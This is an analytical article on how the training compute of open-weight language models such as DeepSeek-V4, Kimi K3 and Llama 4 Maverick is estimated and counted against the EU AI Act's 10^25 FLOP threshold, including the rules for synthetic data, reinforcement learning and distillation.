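The released model has also changed since the report. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, DeepSeek replaced the preview in August 2026 with a production version that has a reported 1.7 trillion parameters. It has the same structure as the preview, plus a module that speeds up answers by drafting several tokens ahead. DeepSeek says its agent abilities are "greatly enhanced", which suggests further training not counted in the 33 trillion tokens.

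Using V4-Pro's total parameters by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 33 times too high and would put the model above the European, Californian and New York thresholds.

### Above the line only by outside estimate

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, including both open and closed models, and ends in mid-2025. It includes none of the 2026 releases in the table above, so a model's absence from the list is not evidence that the model is below the threshold.

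Epoch AI compiled the list by checking new releases from the leading developers, the top scorers on benchmarks and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. Where it could, it estimated each candidate's compute from the model's parameter count and amount of training data, or from the chips used and the training time. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B share one entry. A further 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

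Two open models are on the list although their developers did not publish all the inputs needed to calculate training compute. For Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI estimated 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. Epoch AI labels this estimate "high-precision", although it relies partly on public remarks. For Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, it estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores, details of an earlier model and information about the company's chips, and labels the estimate "low-precision".

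The Mistral estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about twice the threshold, but estimates based on benchmarks are off by about a factor of two on average, so the true figure could be close to the threshold. The Grok-2 estimate is further above it. Outsiders can't reproduce either figure from a technical report, as they can for Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Two more entries have solid figures but may not be open models. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Pangu Ultra, from the Chinese company Huawei, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP based on its parameters and data. The list does not record whether a model's weights are public. Pangu Ultra belongs beside Inkling in the table only if Huawei has released the weights for download.

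The other is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be the largest open model by training compute. Meta announced it before it had finished training. Epoch AI's entry describes the estimate as preliminary and the model as still in training, so the entry is not evidence that the model has been released.

### Where a missing number leaves no answer

Many developers publish a model's size more prominently than the amount of data behind it. With the active parameters alone, an outsider can still work out how many tokens would take the model to the threshold:

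D = 10^25 ÷ (6 · P)

A model with 20 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP at 83 trillion tokens, one with 40 billion at 42 trillion, and a dense model with 70 billion at 24 trillion. Comparing these token counts with the amounts of data developers now use often shows whether a model is more likely to be above or below the threshold.

The most important case is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. The model would therefore reach the threshold if trained on 16 trillion tokens.

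Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, K2, on just under that amount of data. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens, which would require 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of K3's size. Moonshot then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens to produce K2.5, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). If K3 was trained on as much data as both stages combined, its pre-training took 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

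Every 2026 model in the table with a known token count was trained on more than 16 trillion tokens. The lowest count is 17 trillion, which the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee. Training K3 on that many tokens would take 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so K3 is probably above the threshold. This is an inference from other developers' token counts, not a result based on Moonshot's own figures.

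*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, and the overview page of Diogenes's study notes, *Kimi K3*, both give the parameter counts but not the number of tokens. The place to look for that number is Moonshot's own 47-page report.

Guessing the active parameters is also unreliable. In the discussion of *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a commenter estimated "maybe 65B" active parameters from the number of experts K3 uses per token. The published figure was 60% higher because the shared experts, which process every token, are very large. Using the guess would have put the crossing point at 26 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion.

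NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra could be above or below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, depending on how much data it was trained on. A listing in Best AI Roundup's *MoonshotAI* gives it 550 billion parameters with 55 billion active, so it would cross the threshold at about 30 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on more tokens than that, and Trinity Large on far fewer.

For Mistral Large 4, even the active parameter count is missing. Stanciuc (2026) reported the release in October 2026 in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The other models of about that size in the table have 32 to 63 billion active parameters, which would put the crossing point between 26 and 52 trillion tokens. Mistral also trained the model for three extra weeks before releasing the weights, and that training counts toward the EU total.

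Total parameters are even less useful for estimating the training compute of a model that has not been built yet. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* that the Chinese company MiniMax was building an open model with 2.7 trillion parameters. That is almost the size of K3, but the model's training compute will depend on how many of those parameters each token uses.

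Pre-training alone almost certainly leaves DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash well below the threshold, although the published figures are incomplete (DeepSeek, 2026). The model, announced in September, has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it reads input and 16 billion when it writes output. Even with 16 billion active, pre-training would need about 104 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than three times what DeepSeek used for V4-Flash. DeepSeek also mentions larger-scale reinforcement learning, which this estimate does not include.

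Training compute can be estimated from chip-hours instead of a token count. OpenAI reports about 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss-120b, its 2025 open model. At 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak speed, that comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at peak speed throughout, the total would be only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some developers have never published their models' token counts. *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, Tramel's table of open models last updated in February 2026, lists the count for xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed. With 79 billion active parameters, Grok-1 would have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold at 21 trillion tokens, a large dataset for a model released in March 2024. By comparison, the table lists 12 trillion tokens for DBRX, which the American company Databricks released the same month.

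The table leaves out several other prominent models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, the GLM-5 series up to 5.3, the newest open Qwen models, Mistral Large 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. Their absence is not evidence of how much training compute they used or what their developers have disclosed. If a developer's report gives the active parameter count and the number of training tokens, readers can use the same formula to compare the model with the thresholds.

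### The 10^26 thresholds

Llama 3.1 405B has the highest developer-reported total in the table, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 38% of the Californian and New York thresholds. Inkling is at 11%. Kimi K3's token count is missing, but it would need 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than three times as many as any model in the table, so it is unlikely to exceed the thresholds.

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, at 4.6 × 10^26. Because this estimate comes from outside xAI, Grok-3 would not count as an open model above 10^26 on its developer's own figures, even if xAI published the weights.

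### Why sparse models stay below the line

Almost every strong open model of 2026 in the table has a sparse, or mixture-of-experts, design. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one shared expert and 384 specialised experts, and it sends each token to the shared expert and six of the specialised ones. The model can store what it has learned in all 1.6 trillion parameters, but the compute for a token depends on the 3% that process it.

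Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, has eight times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It was trained on about half as many tokens and took four times the compute. DeepSeek nevertheless says that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, is only three to six months behind the leading closed models of early 2026. Some of that progress comes from better data and post-training, but sparsity also contributes a lot.

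Adding experts without using more of them per token takes almost no extra training compute. In *Read on Kimi-K2*, jianyuh (2025) recounts Moonshot's finding that adding experts this way lowers prediction error for the same number of operations.

The two estimates of how much compute this saves are fairly close. A summary of *Every Activation Boosted*, the paper on the Ling 2.0 models, gives a reduction of about seven times compared with dense models. The commenter who guessed K3's active parameters estimated that using about one parameter in 30 is equivalent to having six times the compute.

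Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, provides the most concrete number. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a sparse model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, achieved a 6.7-fold theoretical speed-up over the project's dense recipe. On real chips the gain was only 3.6-fold, because sparse models use the hardware less efficiently. The theoretical figure is the relevant one for a legal threshold because these thresholds are measured in operations, not time.

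If a factor of six or seven also holds for much larger models, a sparse model trained with 10^25 FLOP is comparable to a dense one trained with 6 or 7 × 10^25. That is a big assumption, because the Marin test used only about 10^23 FLOP and changed other parts of the recipe too. Still, it suggests that the European threshold is considerably more lenient for sparse models than for dense ones. Epoch AI finds that the best open models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in capability. Several of these open models would not be presumed to pose systemic risk based on their pre-training figures.

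DeepSeek's models show the same effect from one generation to the next. V4-Flash has about a third of the active parameters of DeepSeek-V3.2 and less than half the total parameters, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the base version of V4-Flash does better on most benchmarks. Pre-training V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

Sparsity lowers the compute for each token, but developers can offset this by training on more tokens or making more parameters active. Inkling passed 10^25 FLOP with fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Moonshot instead more than tripled the active parameters between K2 and K3. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot argues in its report that open developers have invested too little in larger models and more data, and that the gap to the best closed models will widen unless they catch up. A developer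 that follows this advice and trains a model with 100 billion active parameters will pass 10^25 FLOP before reaching 17 trillion tokens.

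## Counting synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The EU counts more than pre-training compute toward its 10^25 FLOP threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". In Annex A.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of what to include and exclude, and warns that the list may change as the technology does.

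Llama 3.1 405B is already at almost four times the threshold, so counting synthetic data and reinforcement learning doesn't change whether it exceeds it. Including them can push a model just below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, over it.

### What counts

| Activity | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
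| Training models whose weights the provider merges into the final model or starts it from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) done purely for diagnosis | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |
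| Running a reward model during training | Not addressed |
| Training steps that the developer later rolls back | Not addressed |

The Commission also excludes the training of a teacher model used in distillation, a rule with complications of its own.

The compute used to generate discarded samples counts toward the training total because the developer needed those samples to find the good ones. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. The same rule applies if the developer keeps only 1% of a batch. Compute for failed data-generation experiments is excluded, like that for other exploratory research, so a batch the developer discards entirely doesn't count.

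The rule on merged weights applies to the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For this model, which has 375 billion parameters, the developers trained five experts by reinforcement learning, each for a different domain, and then merged their weights. The compute used to train all five counts toward the model's total. A provider would presumably count their shared pre-training only once, though the guidelines don't say so. Counting it for each expert would make the total nearly five times too high.

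Rollbacks are a smaller gap in the rules. When the prediction error suddenly jumped during pre-training, the K2-Horizon team often restarted the largest model from an earlier checkpoint. It went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by more than 4,000 steps. The abandoned steps don't contribute to the final parameters, so the general rule suggests leaving them out. An architecture-based estimate excludes them automatically if it uses the tokens in the accepted run. A hardware-based estimate includes them unless the provider subtracts their chip-hours.

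### What it costs to generate a token

Of the 6 · P operations needed to train on a token, the forward pass accounts for 2 · P. Generating a token needs only that pass, so it takes about 2 · G, where G is the number of active parameters in the model that generates the data. If the developer keeps only a share r of what it generates, the cost per kept token is:

2 · G ÷ r

If the generator is the same size as the trained model and the developer keeps every sample, generation takes 2 · P FLOP per kept token, a third of the compute needed to train on it. If the developer keeps one sample in three, generation takes as much compute as training. If it keeps one in ten, generation takes 20 · P FLOP per kept token, more than three times as much as training, and the two together take 26 · P.

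These figures are minimums, because the generator must also process its prompt, at about 2 · G per token. Rephrasing a web page into a text of the same length therefore takes twice the minimum compute. For one *K2-Horizon* dataset, the developers gave the generator each question along with eight full documents retrieved for it.

A model's reasoning adds tokens that may be left out of the training dataset. In K2-Horizon's instruction-following data, the median reasoning is 3,600 tokens long and the median answer is 465. The developers trained on both, but kept only the final text in another dataset. At these medians, keeping only the answer would mean generating almost nine tokens for each one kept, even if no answers were rejected.

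Discarded samples also tend to be longer than the rest. About 11% of K2-Horizon's programming solutions hit a 32,000-token limit. Judging by the number and total length of the solutions the team kept, those 11% accounted for roughly a quarter of all the tokens generated.

Most of the generators that developers name are small, which keeps the compute for generation down. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean open model, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC-synthetic dataset as 1.9 trillion tokens generated by a 12-billion-parameter model. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, describes about 950 billion words of questions and answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, or around 1.3 trillion tokens at a typical four tokens for every three words.

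| Dataset | Generator | Tokens kept | Generation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-synthetic | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.9T | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| K2-V2 questions and answers | Mistral-7B | about 1.3T | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| K2-Horizon maths solutions, one of two sets | Qwen3-32B | 0.8T | 5.1 × 10^22 |

The table counts only the tokens that were kept, not prompts or discarded output. Generating each dataset took about half a percent of the EU threshold or less. Generation compute becomes important when the generator is large, the developer discards most of the output, or the model being trained is already close to the threshold.

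### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's headroom

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the last position. By the simple formula its pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves about 3 × 10^23 before the threshold. (Counting attention may leave nothing at all.) With 49 billion active parameters, a model of the same size would use up that headroom by generating about 3 trillion tokens:

(3 × 10^23) ÷ (2 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^12 tokens

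This sum applies to synthetic text within the 33 trillion pre-training tokens, because the pre-training figure already includes the cost of training on it. For new data in later stages, the developer pays for generation and training together, and the limit is about 0.76 trillion tokens:

(3 × 10^23) ÷ (8 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 0.76 × 10^12 tokens

If DeepSeek kept only one new sample in ten, 0.23 trillion kept tokens would be enough.

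Three trillion tokens is 9% of V4-Pro's pre-training data. *DeepSeek-V4* lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents in its data section but doesn't give the synthetic share. It also mentions filtering mass-produced machine text out of the web data. Other developers have used far more than 9% synthetic data. About 10 trillion of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model are synthetic. DeepSeek could have avoided most of the generation compute by using a smaller model. V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, would have to generate about 11 trillion tokens to use up the headroom.

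Post-training could close the gap more easily. The K2-Horizon team fine-tuned its largest model on 330 billion tokens. Training V4-Pro on that many tokens would take 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the gap. If V4-Pro had also generated those tokens and DeepSeek had kept one sample in ten, generation and training together would have taken 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the whole gap.

### Reinforcement learning

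In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts toward the training total unless the developer publishes them. The compute used for the updates also counts.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 · P FLOPs for each rollout token and 6 · P for each trained token. Some methods also pass each rollout through a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy that keeps the new one from drifting too far, which adds another 2 · P per token. Reinforcement learning therefore takes 8 · P FLOPs per token, or 10 · P with a reference model, if the developer trains once on every rollout. It takes more per trained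 token if the developer discards some rollouts.

At 8 · P, V4-Pro's headroom again allows 0.76 trillion tokens. If V4-Pro made 30 million attempts, roughly as many as Inkling, an average of 25,000 tokens per attempt would bring it to the threshold. That is not especially long for a model of this kind, since DeepSeek recommends a context window of at least 384,000 tokens for V4's most intensive reasoning mode.

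In its actual post-training, DeepSeek trained specialist models for domains such as mathematics and coding, with different versions for different levels of reasoning effort, and then used more than ten of them to teach a single model. Whether the compute used to train the specialists counts depends on the rule for teacher models. But the final model learned from text it generated itself, so the compute for generating that text and for the resulting updates belongs in its total.

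The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model, which scores the attempts, but don't mention the compute used to run it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) measured the compute used for scoring separately. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and divided the compute between rollouts, updates and scoring. Simple rules that check the final answer used almost no compute, while a process reward model, which judges the intermediate steps, used a noticeable share of the budget. For a 3-billion-parameter model, updates used about 72% of the compute in the best run with rule-based scoring, but 44% in the best run with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

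Scoring text can take more compute than generating it. The usual formula counts about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations to read a token, while a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion to write it.

The guidelines are better read as counting the compute used to run a reward model. The scores determine how the parameters change, so this compute contributes to the model's capabilities and is not purely diagnostic. The exclusion for auxiliary models refers only to training them, though a provider could argue that the Commission meant to leave them out of the count altogether. If the reward model is as large as the model it scores, including it raises the compute from 8 · P to 10 · P, or by 25%.

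DeepSeek V4 acts as its own reward model for tasks that a simple program can't check, and DeepSeek trains it directly to judge better. The Commission excludes the training of reward models "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", but it also tells providers to include any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. These rules conflict here, because training V4 as a judge fits both. Including that compute seems right, since the updates change the model that DeepSeek releases, but a provider could defend leaving it out.

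### What developers disclose

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) stated that pre-training still accounted for the "vast majority" of training compute for the most advanced models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is consistent with this, listing post-training as 0.2% of chip-hours. However, DeepSeek also trained V3 on reasoning data generated by its R1 models, and the report's breakdown of hours does not list that generation separately.

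More recent reports give a less uniform picture. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the published token counts and 23.6 billion active parameters give the following estimates:

| Stage | Amount | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15.1T tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Mid-training | 1.9T tokens | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 330B tokens | 4.7 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 days | Depends on the number of chips |

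Mid-training, which continues pre-training on better data and longer contexts, adds 13%, and fine-tuning adds 2%. Some developers include mid-training in their pre-training token count, so adding up the stages can count it twice.

The 4.7 days of reinforcement learning cover only the longest chain of runs, and others ran in parallel. If the runs kept 1,000 of the team's Nvidia H200 chips busy at 40% of peak speed, they took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% to 8% of pre-training. The project's public training logs may show how many chips it used. The total would still leave out the compute used to generate data for mid-training and post-training. The developers released the programs that produce this data, but releasing a program that generates similar data does not give the public access to the data itself.

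*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, gives chip-hours for each stage. Supervised fine-tuning took about 17,200 of roughly 53,200 hours, or 32%, and reinforcement learning took 763 hours, or 1.4%. Fine-tuning's share is this large partly because the hours start with continued pre-training rather than training from scratch. The hours also leave out the compute used to run translation models, which the EU would count if it produced private training data.

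Arcee's Trinity Large is very likely below the threshold even with synthetic data counted, though its exact total is unknown. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* states that an outside company, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages. The report's data section doesn't name the generator or give its size. Pre-training took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so generating 8 trillion tokens would bring the total to the threshold only if the generator had about 540 billion active parameters. If DatologyAI kept only one in ten of the tokens it generated, 54 billion would be enough. Rephrasing usually doesn't require a model that large or discarding that many tokens.

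Outsiders can't make even this kind of estimate when a report only mentions that synthetic data was used. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SKT, lists new synthetic data from open and in-house models among its 8.2 trillion training tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, including synthetic examples that the developer processed in-house. To add the compute used to generate the data, an outsider also needs the number of synthetic tokens, the size of each generator and the share discarded.

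The figures above are not enough to calculate the EU total for any of these models, though K2-Horizon's come closest. The missing compute could change DeepSeek-V4-Pro's classification, but *DeepSeek-V4* gives neither tokens nor chip-hours for post-training. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report the compute for rollouts, updates and scoring separately, along with the total, which would provide most of the missing information.

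It is uncertain whether post-training will keep growing relative to pre-training. In experiments with very small models, some with 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning should get a larger share of compute as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and reaches a different result, in which pre-training always gets the largest share and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls. Neither paper is strong evidence about models trained with close to 10^25 FLOP.

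### The exclusion for public data

The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". A developer that collects text from the web can't tell how much of it came from a model or how large that model was.

The exclusion also makes sense for known datasets. KORMo's developers used a trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC-synthetic, but they did not generate them and may not know how many samples NVIDIA discarded. Without the exclusion, every developer that used the dataset would have to count the same generation compute again.

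The AI Office's consultation draft had no exclusion for public data. Instead, it let providers use reasonable estimates if they had bought a dataset or generated it with someone else's model, since they might not know the rejection rate. The final annex drops that passage. Non-public data from a supplier such as DatologyAI still counts, and the provider has only the general 30% margin to cover what it doesn't know.

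The Commission's reason doesn't apply to a provider that generates data and then publishes it, because that provider knows which data is synthetic and how much compute it took to generate. The K2-Horizon team, for example, lists the generator and number of tokens for many of its datasets. But the exclusion applies to a provider's own data as well as anyone else's, so the compute used to generate a dataset no longer counts once the provider publishes it.

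Publishing synthetic data can determine whether a model near the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Suppose DeepSeek had used a model the size of V4-Pro to generate 10 trillion of its 33 trillion pre-training tokens. If the data stayed private, generating it would add 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to 1.07 × 10^25, so the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. If DeepSeek published the data, the total for the same model would remain 9.7 × 10^24, below the threshold.

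A developer may be able to exclude all the compute used to generate synthetic data by publishing only the samples it keeps. The Commission treats the compute used for discarded samples as part of the compute needed to produce the kept ones. By the same logic, if the kept samples are public, the compute for the discarded ones would not count either. A developer could then generate 3 trillion tokens, publish and train on the best 300 billion, and count none of the compute used for generation. The guidelines also don't specify when the data must become public, or whether data behind a registration form or a restrictive licence is "publicly accessible".

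Recital 111 also provides a legal objection, because it lists synthetic data generation as part of the total without exempting public data. The Court of Justice could therefore decide that the compute a provider uses to generate data counts even after the provider publishes that data.

Providers probably have little incentive to publish data for this reason. Generation is usually a small part of total compute, and publishing a good dataset gives it to competitors. K2-Horizon gained nothing from the exclusion, since even with a 32-billion-parameter generator, its 10 trillion synthetic tokens would have required about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, leaving the largest model far below the threshold. Public datasets let outsiders inspect a model's training data, which regulators may want to encourage. The Commission could keep most of these benefits and still close the gap by limiting the exclusion to data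 that the provider neither generated nor commissioned.

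## Whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's compute

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A student is often more capable than its own training compute would suggest, because it also benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher (the "parent model"), but it must count the compute used to generate non-public training data with the teacher.

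The exclusion can change how the EU classifies a model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but adding the training compute of its teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, brings the total to over 5 × 10^25. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with another part of the guidelines, which treats a provider's later work on a model, possibly including distillation, as part of the same model.

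### Three forms of distillation

In the simplest form of distillation, the developer samples answers from the teacher and trains the student on them as it would on any other text. This works even if the teacher is a closed model that the developer can reach only through a paid interface.

At each step, the teacher calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but sampled text shows only the tokens selected. A developer that can run the teacher itself can train the student to reproduce these probabilities. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 35%, the student learns that both are reasonable, which it could not learn from one sampled answer.

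In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. The developer compares the two models' probabilities at each token and adjusts the student to bring them closer, so the student learns from the kinds of mistakes it actually makes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a version with several teachers, which minimises this sum:

L = Σ w_i · D(student ‖ teacher_i)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from a teacher's, and w_i is the weight given to each teacher. Earlier work usually estimated D from only the token the student chose, which takes little compute but often makes training unstable. DeepSeek compares the probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

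The table gives the approximate compute per token, where P is the student's active parameter count and T is the teacher's.

| Form | Running the teacher | Running and training the student |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 2 · T to write | 6 · P to train |
| Output probabilities on existing text | 2 · T to read | 6 · P to train |
| On-policy | 2 · T to read | 2 · P to write, 6 · P to train |

If the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, running the teacher on a token takes more compute than training the student on that token.

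The European Commission counts forward passes "used to generate the data", which fits sampled text best. In the other two forms, the teacher produces only probabilities for text that already exists. These passes should also count under the Commission's general rule because the student learns directly from those probabilities, though a provider might argue that producing them is not data generation.

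### How far the exclusion goes

The exclusion applies regardless of who trained the teacher, and "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". In self-distillation, where a model learns from its own output, taking that phrase literally would exclude the model's own pre-training. The Commission almost certainly did not mean this, because pre-training directly updates the model's parameters, and compute that does so always counts.

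A more sensible reading counts training toward the student's compute if it shaped weights that the student started from or absorbed, but not if it shaped only the teacher's weights. The Commission's rule on merged weights works the same way.

Paragraph 23 of the guidelines instead addresses where one model ends and another begins. The Commission notes that distillation, merging and quantisation (storing weights in fewer bits) make this hard to determine, so it defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to it afterwards "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

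If a student belongs to its teacher's lifecycle, it is a systemic-risk model whenever the teacher is. The exclusion would then be no help to the provider, since the student would not be a separate model with its own compute total. The outcome depends on how the provider makes the student:

| How the provider makes the student | Likely lifecycle | Is the teacher's training relevant? |
|---|---|---|
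| Gives it a large pre-training run of its own, with the teacher's output as a target | Its own | No |
| Cuts the teacher down to a smaller network and retrains it | The teacher's | Yes, because the student keeps some of its weights |
| Trains an older, smaller model of its own on the teacher's text | The older model's | No |
| Trains several copies of one base model, then distils them into another copy | The base model's | Disputed for the training after the copies separate |

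The first row is open to challenge because paragraph 23 names distillation and the Commission wants a broad definition. The law firm Orrick reads the final text broadly. Its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the consultation paper with the final guidelines, describes the original provider's later development as "never a new model".

But a student with its own large pre-training run also starts its own lifecycle. The AI Office said in its April 2025 consultation paper that another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. The final guidelines drop that sentence but keep the definition of a large pre-training run. The exclusion would also have almost no effect for in-house teachers if every in-house student belonged to its teacher's lifecycle. A systemic-risk teacher's classification therefore probably covers an in-house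 student made from the teacher's weights, but probably not one that had its own pre-training run.

The consultation paper had a second test for a provider's own models. A modification created a distinct model if it significantly changed systemic risk, and the AI Office presumed such a change when the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Orrick points out that the final guidelines apply this kind of compute test only when another company modifies the model. The original provider can retrain a systemic-risk model with any amount of compute without creating a new one.

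A company might also keep a teacher trained with more than 10^25 FLOP internal and release only the student. Recital 97 of the AI Act, which the consultation paper quotes, exempts some models that a company uses purely internally, but adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The company may therefore still have duties for the teacher, but it is unclear how they would arise, because they normally depend on placing a model on the market.

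### The contrary reading

DLA Piper, another law firm, reaches the opposite conclusion in its summary of the guidelines. It writes that distilled and quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". Smaller variants would then be general-purpose models whenever the original was.

DLA Piper's reading is right for quantised versions, which are the same model with less precise weights. For distilled models, it contradicts the Commission's explicit exclusion. It is also wrong at the 10^23 FLOP threshold DLA Piper discusses, where only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts, because training a teacher does not update the student's parameters. A student trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP on a much larger model's output would be general-purpose on DLA Piper's reading, but would not meet the Commission's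 compute criterion.

The mistake may come from paragraph 23, which mentions distillation and quantisation together. DLA Piper's view would have been easier to defend in April 2025, because the consultation paper had no exclusion for teachers. The AI Office proposed to count activities "directly feeding into the training of the model" and to leave out those before the large pre-training run, so the compute for a teacher trained beforehand could have been counted or left out. The July text settles the point, and the Commission uses that text for enforcement.

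The Court of Justice could still disagree, because training a teacher solely to distill it is arguably intended to enhance the student's capabilities, which is the test in Recital 111.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick in April 2025, with 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion training tokens:

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the output probabilities of Behemoth. Maverick's own training compute is about a fifth of the EU threshold. Adding Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth (5.2 × 10^25 FLOP) brings the total to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold. Maverick had its own large pre-training run, so the lifecycle rule probably doesn't count Behemoth's compute toward Maverick's.

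The exclusion covers Behemoth's training but not the compute used to run it for Maverick's benefit. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, so reading all of Maverick's training tokens would take:

2 × (288 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Running Behemoth over all of Maverick's training data would alone exceed the threshold. Meta avoided most of this compute by distilling during Behemoth's own pre-training, which already required processing the tokens the two models shared. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on the data added for Maverick. If these separate passes covered more than about 13.5 trillion tokens, or 61% of Maverick's data, they would put Maverick over the threshold.

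The guidelines don't address forward passes used for both models. These passes are part of the teacher's training, which a provider may exclude, but they also produce the student's training targets. Excluding them seems more natural, since Meta would have needed the same passes without Maverick. A developer that finished training the teacher and then ran it over the student's data would have to count those passes, even if it ended up with the same two models.

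### DeepSeek-V4's experts

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a harder case because its pre-training alone comes so close to the threshold. The final model learned from more than ten specialist models, which DeepSeek calls experts. DeepSeek fine-tuned each expert on data from its domain, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

The Commission appears to exclude the experts' training compute, because the experts are parent models used in distillation. Merging their weights would have made that compute count, as it does for the largest K2-Horizon model, even though merging and distillation have the same purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* presents distillation as a way to combine the experts without the loss of performance that merging often causes.

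If DeepSeek merged ten experts, training each on 76 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, or 0.76 trillion in all, would close V4-Pro's gap. If it distilled them instead, it could train them on any number of tokens without adding to the model's total compute.

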